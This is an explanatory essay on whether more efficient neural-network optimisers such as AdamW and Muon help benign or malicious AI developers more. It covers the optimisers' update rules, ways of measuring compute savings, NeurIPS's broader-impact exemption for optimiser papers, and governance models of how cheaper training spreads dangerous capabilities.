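# Does more efficient neural-network training help benign or malicious developers more?

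## What a training optimiser does and what "more efficient" means

A training optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a neural network as it learns. A developer supplies a network, a large body of text and many processors, and the optimiser repeatedly computes how to change the network's parameters so that it predicts the text a little better. For about a decade, most developers used an optimiser named Adam or its close variant AdamW. Since 2024, many have switched to Muon, which reaches the same quality of prediction with less computation.

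A more efficient optimiser lowers the cost of training for anyone who uses it. Adam, AdamW and Muon were all published openly, so they are available both to university laboratories and to people who want a model to help with fraud or weapons. Work on optimisers may therefore count as "dual-use research", meaning research that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The dispute is over whether it mainly helps benign or malicious developers.

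A benign developer, as the term is used here, is one who does not intend harm. They may still be careless, for instance by releasing a model without safeguards or storing its parameters where a thief can copy them. A malicious developer builds a model, or adapts someone else's, to do harm. Careless developers complicate accounts of misuse because a count of malicious developers leaves out the damage careless ones do.

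### Training, one step at a time

A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Large language models have billions of them. The parameters are random at the start of training, so the model's predictions are useless.

To improve a model's predictions, a developer needs a score for how bad they are, called the loss. During pretraining, the main phase of a language model's training, the loss depends on the probability the model assigned to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. It is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in fifty gives 3.9. The model's pretraining loss is the average over a large sample of text it has not seen.

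The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* uses a common analogy in which the loss is a mountainous landscape, the gradient is the slope underfoot, and training is walking downhill. Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through the entire training set for each step, so developers estimate it from a small random batch of text.

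Then comes the update, and this is the optimiser's whole job. Given the gradient, it fixes how far and in which direction each parameter moves. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), is one line:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The developer sets the learning rate, which is a small number. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient entry of 2, the parameter drops by 0.2. "Stochastic" refers to the random batches. Most practical versions add momentum, which means they base each step on a decaying sum of past gradients to smooth out the noise between batches.

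### AdamW

SGD has an obvious weakness. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, the first moves ten thousand times as far as the second at every step, and no single learning rate suits both. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave each parameter its own effective step size. Their algorithm keeps two running averages per parameter:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

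Here g is the newest gradient entry, m tracks its recent average and v tracks the recent average of its square. (The decay rates 0.9 and 0.999 are the defaults that Kingma and Ba recommend.) Both averages start at zero and so run too low at first. The algorithm corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ at step t. The parameter then moves by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

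Dividing by √v makes the size of a parameter's step depend on how consistent its gradient is, rather than how large. If the gradient is steady, m and √v have the same size, so their ratio is about 1 and the parameter moves by roughly the learning rate, whether the gradient is 10 or 0.001. If the gradient flips between +10 and −10, m stays near zero while √v stays at 10, and the step shrinks to about a twentieth of the learning rate.

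The W in AdamW stands for weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero to discourage the network from relying on extreme values. Programmers had usually implemented it by adding a penalty to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) pointed out that Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients decay less than they should. AdamW instead applies the decay separately from the gradient, shrinking every weight by the same fraction. On image-recognition tasks, this cut test error by about 15% relative to ordinary Adam.

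### Muon

SGD and AdamW both treat a network's parameters as one long list, but most of those parameters sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that turn one layer's output into the next layer's input. Muon, which the programmer Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed in 2024, computes its update for a whole matrix at once. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that the researchers' company, Moonshot AI, used for large models.

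First, momentum. The optimiser keeps a matrix M of the same shape as the weight matrix W and updates it with each new gradient matrix G:

M ← 0.95 M + G

Up to this point Muon is SGD with momentum.

Second, Muon orthogonalises the momentum matrix M. Any matrix breaks down into a set of independent directions, each with a strength (its singular value). A few directions in M tend to be far stronger than the rest, so a plain momentum step would mostly push W along those few. Muon keeps the directions and resets all the strengths to about 1. If M = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strengths, Muon replaces M with UVᵀ.

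Computing U and V exactly is slow on the processors that developers use for training. Muon approximates the result with a method from numerical analysis, the Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides M by its overall size to get a matrix X, then applies this formula five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315. The formula leaves the directions alone and sends each strength s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. Some arithmetic shows what that does. A direction with strength 0.5 ends, after five rounds, at about 0.77. One with strength 0.01 ends at about 0.70. A fiftyfold gap has shrunk to roughly a tenth. A direction that starts at 0.0001, however, gets only as far as 0.05, and so Muon still largely neglects it. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, study exactly this shortfall, tracking the strengths in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion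 parameters.

Third, the scaled update. The entries of an orthogonalised matrix are smaller the larger the matrix is: for one with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns their typical size is 1/√4096, or 1/64. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply by the square root of the longer side, and by a further 0.2 to bring the step into line with AdamW's typical step. They also add AdamW's weight decay, since without it some weights grew too large over long runs and Muon's advantage faded. With O for the orthogonalised matrix, the full rule is

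W ← W − learning rate × (0.2 × √(longer side) × O + decay × W)

Muon trains only part of the network. AdamW still trains the input and output layers and any parameters that do not form matrices, so a "Muon-trained" model is a product of both optimisers.

Researchers have not settled why this works so well. Liu and colleagues give the common explanation, that evening out the strengths stops the network from learning only along a few dominant directions. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) disputes the geometric account that usually accompanies this explanation, citing evidence that random or even inverted strengths do just as well. For the question of misuse, the mechanism matters less than the size of the saving. But without an agreed theory, researchers can't derive how large the saving will be for a bigger model or a different kind of training, so they have to run experiments to find out.

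### Measuring efficiency

A more efficient optimiser saves computation mainly by needing fewer steps. Each step takes about as much computation as it would with another optimiser, because most of it goes into running text through the network and computing the gradient. It is therefore natural to measure the saving in compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

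*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new training method A′ over an old method A as a function f such that training with A′ on compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with A on compute C. The gain is written as a function of C because a method may save proportionally more, or less, compute in a large run than in a small one, in which case the gain is called scale-dependent. To measure f at one value of C, researchers train with both methods until each reaches the same loss, then divide the old method's compute by the new one's.

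Suppose f = 2 at every scale, which is close to what Liu and colleagues report for Muon against AdamW. A developer who had planned a run of 10²² FLOP can now either reach the same performance with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or use the full 10²² FLOP and reach the performance that would previously have required 2 × 10²².

The first is to stop at the old quality and use half the compute. The run takes 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a developer with only that much compute can now build the same model (an access effect).

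The alternative is to spend the full 10²² FLOP and get the model that would have taken 2 × 10²² before (a performance effect). How much better is that model? Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to their own small language models:

loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable, so no training budget can get a model below it. Only the second term shrinks with compute. Doubling C multiplies that term by 2^(−0.093), or about 0.94, which removes about 6% of the reducible loss. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, within the range of their experiments, the total loss falls from 4.16 to 4.02.

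Halving a developer's bill is a large saving, while using the same gain to cut reducible loss by 6% sounds like a small improvement. On this curve, halving the reducible loss would take about 1,700 times the compute. The exponent varies with the data and with how the developer splits text into pieces. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an exponent of 0.154, at which doubling the compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss. Loss also doesn't translate neatly into ability. A small fall in average loss can come with a noticeable gain at a particular task, including a harmful one, and developers can't tell from the curve which tasks will improve.

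"Efficient" can also refer to things other than compute. Muon's orthogonalisation needs matrix multiplications that AdamW does not, and *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a 2026 write-up of a faster routine for that step, reports that they take between 2% and 17% of total running time, depending on the set-up. A developer who rents processors by the hour therefore saves somewhat less than the reduction in steps suggests. For this reason, Jordan's *Muon optimizer* gives separate figures for the reduction in data and the extra time. Memory can matter as well, and AdamW stores two running averages for every parameter while Muon stores one. Gundlach and colleagues add stability, since a method that makes training less likely to fail partway is useful even if it saves no FLOP. Stability may matter most to an inexperienced team, which has less skill at rescuing a failing run and less money for a second attempt.

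### Why the algorithm is indifferent to purpose

None of the formulas above has a term for the model's purpose. PyTorch's *Muon*, the reference page for the version in a standard machine-learning library, lists all the algorithm's inputs: a learning rate, a weight-decay rate, a momentum factor, a few settings for the Newton–Schulz iteration, the starting parameters and an objective (the loss). In the page's sample code, separate lines run the data through the model, compute the loss and work out the gradients. The optimiser uses those gradients to change the weights, and does not receive the data or the loss function.

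A model's purpose affects those gradients, because they depend on the training text. A batch of virology papers and a batch of recipes push the weights in different directions. But the optimiser receives each gradient as a grid of numbers, and Muon orthogonalises both grids in the same way. A developer could not build a version of Muon that speeds up training for a model that tutors maths but stalls it for one that writes malware, because the algorithm has no input that distinguishes them. Any safeguard has to be applied elsewhere, for example in the choice of training data or in control over who gets the finished model.

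The effects of a more efficient optimiser need not be neutral, even though its update rule is, because the same multiplier helps some developers more than others. If a malicious developer has a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model requires, f = 2 helps very little, since the model stays out of reach. With six-tenths of the compute, f = 2 is enough to bring the model within reach. It does nothing for someone who only misuses existing models. Who benefits depends on developers' budgets, data and skills, none of which are part of the update rule.

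### Four things "mainly helps" can mean

Even if we knew all those facts, the question would have more than one answer, because "mainly helps benign developers" is ambiguous. For example, suppose that training a certain dangerous model takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and that 200 developers can afford it, two of whom are malicious. A new optimiser with f = 2 halves the cost, so that 500 developers can afford it, four of whom are malicious.

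One way to judge whom the optimiser helped more is by the ratio of malicious to benign developers. This fell from 2 malicious developers per 198 benign ones to 4 per 496, so by that measure the optimiser mainly helped benign developers.

Another concerns the number of malicious developers able to do harm, which has doubled. If one successful attack would be a catastrophe, the extra 298 benign developers matter little unless they help prevent it.

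A third measure, total harm, depends on how many malicious developers there are and how much damage each can be expected to do. If benign developers use more efficient training to build better defences, and those defences cut the expected damage per attacker by more than half, total harm falls even though the number of attackers has doubled. Total harm can also rise without any new attackers, if the existing two train stronger models on the same budgets. It also includes harm from careless developers, which the first two measures leave out.

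The last reading is about the defenders' lead, which is the time between their reaching some level of ability and a malicious developer's reaching it. During that time they can find and repair weaknesses. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year, an efficiency gain of f brings any given level forward by log f / log g years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a developer who doubles efficiency (f = 2) reaches a given level about six months sooner. A malicious developer whose compute only doubles each year reaches it twelve months sooner. If the defenders' compute grows 4.1-fold a year and both adopt the optimiser on the same day, a lead of two years therefore shrinks to about eighteen months. The lead does not change if their compute grows equally fast, and it lengthens if the defenders have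 the method to themselves for a while.

People who argue about optimisers and misuse often have different ones of these four measures in mind. Someone who observes that nearly everybody who downloads Muon is law-abiding is talking about the ratio. Someone who fears a single group with a pathogen is counting capable attackers, and could accept that observation without changing their mind. Which measure deserves the most weight depends largely on the kind of harm. Total harm is a sensible measure for fraud, where many small losses add up and banks can adapt. For an attack that only has to succeed once, the number of people able to try it and the time available to prepare matter much more.

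## The view that general optimisation research needs no misuse warning

Researchers who publish a new optimiser seldom have to discuss misuse. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading machine-learning conference) tells them in writing that they don't need to. On this view, a general training method is too far removed from any particular harm for a warning to be worth writing.

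### From a compulsory statement to a checklist

NeurIPS used to ask for more. Its 2020 call for papers, quoted in an online discussion thread titled *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, required every submission to describe the "potential broader impact" of the work, good and bad. The organisers also warned they might reject a paper on ethical grounds, for example if its primary purpose was harm or injury.

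In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) confirmed that the broader impact section was compulsory, but allowed researchers to write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". Those are quite different reasons. A convergence proof may never affect anybody's training run, whereas a general method can be widely used, as Adam was in training most of a decade's neural networks.

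The compulsory section lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the conference's programme chairs, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* why they were replacing it with a list of questions about reproducibility, ethics and societal impact. Authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility, and the chairs wanted to place "minimal burden" on them. Researchers could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit for the first time. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine, though nobody had to use the extra page to discuss harms. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) noted in *AI Ethics Statements* that a paragraph on misuse now took up space that researchers could use for other material.

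The 2026 checklist is stricter about form. NeurIPS rejects any submission that omits it and publishes the answers with each accepted paper. In item 10, on broader impacts, researchers indicate whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society by answering yes, no or "N/A", and justify the answer in a sentence or two. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

The exemption is in the guidance printed under item 10. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational, with no particular application, but asks researchers to point out any "direct path" to a negative application. It gives two examples about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Researchers who improve the quality of generative models may legitimately mention that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but those who invent "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" need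 not point out that it could help people train deepfake models faster. The same wording appears in the checklist attached to *Adaptive Variance Reduction for Stochastic Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2024), so the exemption isn't new this year.

The item ends with ways to mitigate harm, such as releasing models only to approved users, monitoring for misuse, and "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML". Under this item, a better optimiser therefore needs no warning and could also count as a way to mitigate harm.

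NeurIPS doesn't explain what harm efficiency and accessibility are meant to remedy, but it may be environmental. In the 2021 version, Beygelzimer and colleagues listed "environmental impact from training huge models" among their examples of harm, and efficient training is an obvious response to that. The 2026 item keeps the remedy but no longer includes the environment among its examples. Efficiency and accessibility would mitigate misuse only if they helped defenders more than attackers, and people disagree about whether they do.

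Two related sets of rules borrow from NeurIPS but leave out the exemption. One is ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which governs submissions to the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its editors based it largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, but they encourage researchers to discuss risks if they see "a path" to an application, even an indirect one. They also ask researchers to consider dual use and whether the work might benefit some people while harming others. They keep the suggestion about efficiency and accessibility, which corresponds to a harm still on their list of risks, the environmental impact of training huge models.

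The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is closer to NeurIPS. Its 2024 guidelines keep the phrase "direct path" but offer it as one example of what to discuss, alongside harm through misuse and harm to some groups when others benefit. They contain no sentence about optimisers. A researcher submitting the same optimiser paper to all three conferences could therefore leave out misuse with the organisers' explicit permission at NeurIPS, but would at least be asked to consider it at the other two.

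### The case for the exemption

NeurIPS prints no argument beside its rule, but it isn't hard to construct one.

The argument begins with the many steps that separate the research from any harm. Suppose a researcher publishes an optimiser and a gang of fraudsters eventually uses it to train a model that imitates people's voices. For the fraud to happen, somebody must also write usable software, and the gang must collect recordings, obtain processors, train the model and find victims. If a user of the optimiser has a one-in-ten chance of going on to each of four harmful steps, the chance of completing all four is one in ten thousand. Even then, the optimiser only saves the gang compute, since it could have trained the same model with AdamW using perhaps twice as much. Publishing a finished voice-imitation model, by contrast, removes most of the steps.

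An optimiser's inventor would also be little better than a layperson at forecasting its misuse, because proving that an algorithm converges, or timing it against AdamW, teaches nobody about fraud or weapons. One commenter in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* made this complaint as soon as the 2020 rule appeared, saying that machine-learning researchers have no training in analysing social consequences and would "think of wildly different things" without guidance. The commenter added that it wasn't clear who does have such training.

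A warning that would be true of every paper also tells nobody anything. Suppose a reviewer hopes to use warnings to pick out the risky papers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a paper is risky, once the reviewer has read its warning, are

prior odds × P(warning | risky) / P(warning | harmless)

If every optimiser paper carries the same sentence about misuse, the sentence doesn't help readers judge which papers are riskier. Writing it takes researchers' time, and readers may learn to skip the section where a more serious warning would appear.

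Finally, the benefits are as general as the risks and easier to see. Anyone who trains a network can get the same result with less money and electricity, and a university group with few processors can attempt work that only a company could afford before.

### What researchers wrote in 2020

Part of this argument can be checked because the 2020 requirement made researchers write something, even if only "not applicable". Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted by NeurIPS that year. Of the 125 papers mainly about optimisation, 24% opted out, against 10% of all papers. Their statements averaged 118 words, against 169 overall. The category covers optimisation in general, so not all 125 papers concern neural networks. The opt-out figures also involve some judgement, because the team counted any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the shorter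 ones by hand. Still, about three-quarters of the optimisation papers included a statement, although many of the researchers could have claimed that their work was too general to need one.

Three papers that introduced new optimisers show how much the statements varied. *AdaBelief Optimizer* (2020) presents a variant of Adam that sizes each step by how far the observed gradient differs from the predicted one. Its developers named no harmful use. They wrote that the method could speed up the development of deep learning, but that social impact is "mainly determined by each application rather than by optimizer", which is the reasoning behind the exemption.

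*Practical Quasi-Newton Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduces K-BFGS, a training method that estimates how the gradient changes as the weights move. Its developers expected it to save "a substantial amount of energy" and listed good uses for the resulting networks, including medical diagnosis and work on climate change. They conceded that others could use the algorithm to train models that build psychological profiles, invade privacy or justify biases, but concluded that misuse of any efficient optimiser was beyond the control of their work.

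*On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) includes a misuse warning. It introduces Fromage, an optimiser that changes each layer's weights by a fixed proportion of their overall size, about 1% per step at the recommended setting. That setting worked on all four of the main test tasks, whereas SGD and Adam needed different learning rates for different tasks. The paper says this might reduce training time and energy, make it easier for people to train and deploy networks "without human oversight", and make more complex networks feasible. It concludes that the work could make a powerful tool "both easier to use and easier to abuse".

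The K-BFGS warning would fit any optimiser paper ever written, so it bears out the complaint about uninformative warnings. The Fromage statement doesn't, because it follows from a property that many optimisers lack. A reader learns from it that the method might reduce the skill needed to train a network, as well as the compute. Bernstein and colleagues needed no knowledge of crime to write it. They did need to know what their algorithm made easier, and they had just measured that. (The danger was probably slight for language models. On the one test with a transformer, the type of network behind them, Fromage finished with a perplexity of 66 and Adam with 37, where lower is better.)

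Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 statements from the same conference and sorted their contents into themes. They recorded how researchers described consequences (as good or bad, specific or vague, certain or uncertain), which areas of life the statements mentioned and what they recommended doing about the harms. Efficiency was among those areas. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the study, 24% of the statements mentioned bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy and 10% the environment. Some researchers left out negative consequences or declared that there were none, and others wrote only about effects on their own technical field.

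Ashurst and colleagues found a similar tilt by counting words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, since a researcher can describe a benefit without using any such word. They also cite a survey in which just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on the statement. When a statement doesn't mention misuse, it is therefore hard to tell whether the researcher thought hard and found none or was short of time.

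### Indirect effects can still be large

The long chain of steps makes harm unlikely for any one user, but generality increases the number of users. If 100,000 people use the optimiser and each has the earlier one-in-ten-thousand chance of completing all four steps, the expected number who complete them is ten. If fifty people use a specialised deepfake tool with only one step left, again with a one-in-ten chance of completing it, the expected number is five, half as many as for the optimiser.

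These numbers are invented, and different ones reverse the result. If the optimiser accounts for a tenth of the damage in each of its ten cases, and the deepfake tool for all the damage in its five, the tool does five times as much damage. Counting the steps doesn't show which numbers are closer to the truth, because that depends on how many people use each method and how much difference it makes to them.

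The distinction between NeurIPS's two examples is also not clear-cut. Under the item, a researcher might warn about better generative models but need not mention faster training. Yet a developer can use the compute saved by faster training to make a better model (the performance effect). Defenders of the exemption could fairly answer that one doubling of efficiency improves quality only a little (by about 6% of the reducible loss, on the language-model curve from the previous section). However, the item's criterion is how directly the research leads to harmful uses, not how large its effect is.

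Some general training methods are closer to misuse than others. *ChunkFT* (2026) presents a way to fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, using less memory. Anyone who wants to adapt a downloaded open-weight model on modest hardware needs a method like this, and can skip the expensive work of building a model from scratch. *ChunkFT* states in its checklist that it "focuses on an optimization method" and has no dedicated discussion of broader impacts. The rules allow this answer, but the method is much closer to being used to modify a model than a theorem about convergence is, and the checklist doesn't distinguish between them.

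### A rule about disclosure is not a finding of safety

The exemption concerns what researchers have to write, but it is easily mistaken for a claim that they have nothing to write about. The NeurIPS form encourages this mistake by defining the answer "N/A" on item 10 to mean that the work has no societal impact. *Adaptive Variance Reduction for Stochastic Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* answers "N/A" on the grounds that a primarily theoretical paper has "no potential negative social impact". *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements* (2023) goes further, stating in reply to the neighbouring item on the conference's code of ethics that optimisation research touches on none of the code's major concerns.

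Other papers stay closer to what the exemption supports. *Nesterov acceleration despite very noisy gradients* (2023) justifies its answer by saying that its topic may be foundational but is "impossible to link directly to societal impact". *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) says that its theoretical work is expected to have no "direct societal impact". Both answers leave room for an indirect effect. A handful of papers can't show how common each reading of the exemption is, but they show that researchers have read the same rule in a weaker and a stronger sense.

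The stronger reading is hard to reconcile with the code of ethics. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks researchers to consider "foreseeable situations" in which their technology could cause harm through direct application, side effects or misuse. It also lists greenhouse-gas emissions, which efficient training plainly affects, as a concern. Researchers no longer have to write a separate section on negative impacts, but NeurIPS still tells them to consider those impacts. So an optimiser's inventor may leave item 10 nearly blank and still be obliged to think about misuse.

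There is also no sign that anyone at NeurIPS measured how optimisers help malicious developers before exempting them. Beygelzimer and colleagues justified the checklist by its clarity and its light burden on authors, and did not discuss optimisers. Under the 2026 checklist, a paper whose main contribution is a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it. The item on safeguards against misuse covers data and trained models. An optimiser paper can therefore satisfy the whole checklist while explaining the algorithm in full and leaving out who might use it. That may well be the right policy, but deciding whether to publish requires comparing the benefits with the risks. Item 10 doesn't include that comparison, which later sections take up.

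### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the exemption can accept nearly all of this. They might reply that the exemption is only a rule about what papers must include, and that such a rule has to work for a very large number of papers. NeurIPS received over 9,400 full submissions in 2020, after five years of growth at roughly 40% a year. Requiring a paragraph on misuse from every optimisation paper would mostly produce what the 2020 requirement did, which was statements of about a hundred words written in under an hour. Under the exemption, a team with something particular to report, as Bernstein and colleagues had, can still report it.

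They can add that a single paper is the wrong place to assess a trend. If dozens of improvements to optimisers, processors and data make training cheaper, any danger comes from their combined effect. Someone who tracks that effect and also knows something about malicious developers could judge the danger far better than dozens of researchers who each see one small part.

This is a good argument against a standard warning, and it probably justifies the exemption for most optimiser papers, whose methods save little or are never used. It is weaker when a method halves the cost of training or removes most of the tuning, because the researcher already knows from experiments how large the saving is, at what scale it appears and what hardware or skill it makes unnecessary. Those facts differ from paper to paper, so reporting them would give reviewers information that a standard warning can't. Anyone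 tracking the total would also need them, but none of the three conferences' guidelines gives anyone that job.

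## The view that cheaper training brings dangerous capability within more developers' reach

Training a model to any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year, and many AI governance researchers who have studied this trend find it worrying. As the price falls, more developers can afford the training, and eventually they will include some who mean harm. A better optimiser speeds this up. On this view, it is little comfort that the optimiser's inventor is many steps away from any crime, because the optimiser lowers the price of training, which is one of the obstacles along the way.

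### The model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) gave this view its fullest statement in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They treat training as two conversions. Money buys compute, and the training algorithm turns compute into a model with a certain performance:

compute = H(money)

performance = A(compute) = A(H(money))

H is hardware price performance, or how much compute a given sum buys, and A is algorithmic efficiency. Together they make up "compute investment efficiency", which relates a developer's spending on training compute to the performance of the resulting model. Better chips improve H and better optimisers improve A. For instance, an optimiser with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 replaces A(b) with A(2b), where b is the developer's compute.

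AI chips and training algorithms have both improved quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

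Any gain in training efficiency has an access effect, meaning that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, meaning that each developer can get better performance for the same budget. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) introduced these terms to describe what happens when models learn as much from less data.

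More efficient training normally helps both the leading developers and those behind them, but when a task has a performance ceiling, it can help mainly those behind. Computers could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more efficient training barely improves the leaders' results on that task but still lets others catch up.

Pilz and colleagues connect this to misuse by distinguishing a model's performance, which a developer can measure directly (for example, as loss), from its capabilities, meaning the tasks it can do in the world. They then consider a large company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. Suppose a dangerous capability X, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. As training becomes more efficient,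 the large company can afford to, then the smaller firm, and finally the individual. By the time the smaller firm has X, the large company may have a more dangerous capability, Y.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They later relax all three assumptions. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, so their lead may be longer than the simple model implies. But when a company publishes an AI model's weights, or a thief steals them, other people get capability X without training anything.

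They also note an exception to the rule that the largest developers encounter dangers first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. Such specialised biological models could be dangerous yet cheap to train, in which case compute was never much of a barrier to building them.

### What one optimiser does to the timetable

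Pilz and colleagues describe a long decline in the cost of training, and any one optimiser contributes a single step to it. Their figures give a rough idea of how large that step is. If hardware halves the cost of training every 24 months and algorithms halve it every nine, the two together halve it about every six and a half months. If a large developer spends $100 million on a training run, a small one spends $1 million, and neither budget changes, the small developer reaches each level of performance about 43 months after the large one.

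A newly published optimiser might double efficiency, on top of the existing trend. If neither developer had reached capability X yet, both would reach it six and a half months sooner, and the gap between them would still be 43 months. If the large developer already had X, only the small developer would reach it sooner, and the gap would shrink to about 37 months. Heim and Pilz's summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, calls this gap the "critical period" because it is the time society has to prepare. The optimiser would therefore shorten the critical period for dangers that the leaders have already discovered. Future dangers would arrive sooner, but their critical period would stay the same length.

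The estimate of six and a half months may be too high or too low, since the nine-month figure comes from image recognition. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A doubling equals nearly eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress at the low end of that range and about two months at the high end.

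The access effect is easy to see in data on language models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The least compute used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50 among ten major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when smaller developers were included.

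Only part of this came from methods that anyone could copy. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field accounts for a factor of 7.5. The rest reflects differences between companies and between individual models, such as in data or the use of a larger model as a teacher. A malicious developer starting from scratch with published methods would therefore probably get a much smaller saving than the headline figures.

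### What they recommend

Most of Pilz and colleagues' recommendations concern the critical period, and none asks researchers to stop publishing optimisers. They want large developers, which will usually reach a dangerous capability first, to test their models for such capabilities and tell governments what they find. They suggest that governments monitor the biggest computing clusters and that cloud companies check who their customers are. They also want developers to give outside researchers controlled access to advanced models instead of publishing the weights, because publication ends the critical period immediately.

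Governments and companies would then use the time to build defences. For example, a leading model could find and fix software vulnerabilities before criminals can exploit them with weaker models, and governments could require companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to slow the spread of capabilities that heavily favour attackers, and they mention moratoria on specific areas of research as a last resort. Heim and Pilz add that limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute may be a rational way to "buy time".

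In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) build on this model and put more weight on defence. They cite a count of 29 organisations that had trained models with more compute than GPT-3, and they argue that overseeing every developer becomes impractical as the number grows. They divide the alternatives into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For example, a company whose staff receive emails meant to trick them into giving up passwords could make employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence) and keep false documents on its servers to mislead whoever gets in (remedy).

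All of this depends on someone noticing the danger in time. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that without rigorous testing, a developer may overlook a dangerous capability until the model is widely available, so that much of the critical period passes before anyone starts to prepare. It is also unclear how much society would achieve with more time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested.

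### When misuse starts to pay

Pilz and colleagues count the developers who can afford a capability, but do not model whether those developers would choose to use it for harm. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) consider that choice in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. Fine-tuning needs far less compute than pretraining, but it also uses an optimiser, and they discuss better optimisers as one way to reduce its cost. Another is LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model instead of the model's own weights. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of parameters to train by a factor of about 10,000.

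Their example is a chemical attack by a small group. A group that wants to carry one out will do so if the benefit it sees outweighs the effort and risk. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change the benefit, which depends on the group's motives. But it may reduce the effort and risk, since a suitably fine-tuned model could coach the group through tasks it would otherwise get wrong. Some groups that would have narrowly decided against an attack would then go ahead.

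The argument requires only that some such groups be nearly indifferent about whether to attack, even if most would not. Nobody knows how many are. In 2023, Chan and colleagues thought the models of the time would not help much with a chemical attack, and their argument was about later models.

People who hold this view concede that defenders' costs fall as well. If cheaper fine-tuning made it easier for states to catch and punish attackers, attacks could become riskier, and fewer groups would find them worthwhile. But they doubt that this happens much. States often fail to identify attackers because they lack sensors in the right places, and fail to punish them because they are in another country. Cheaper training solves neither problem. States that do need a model to process information can already afford one.

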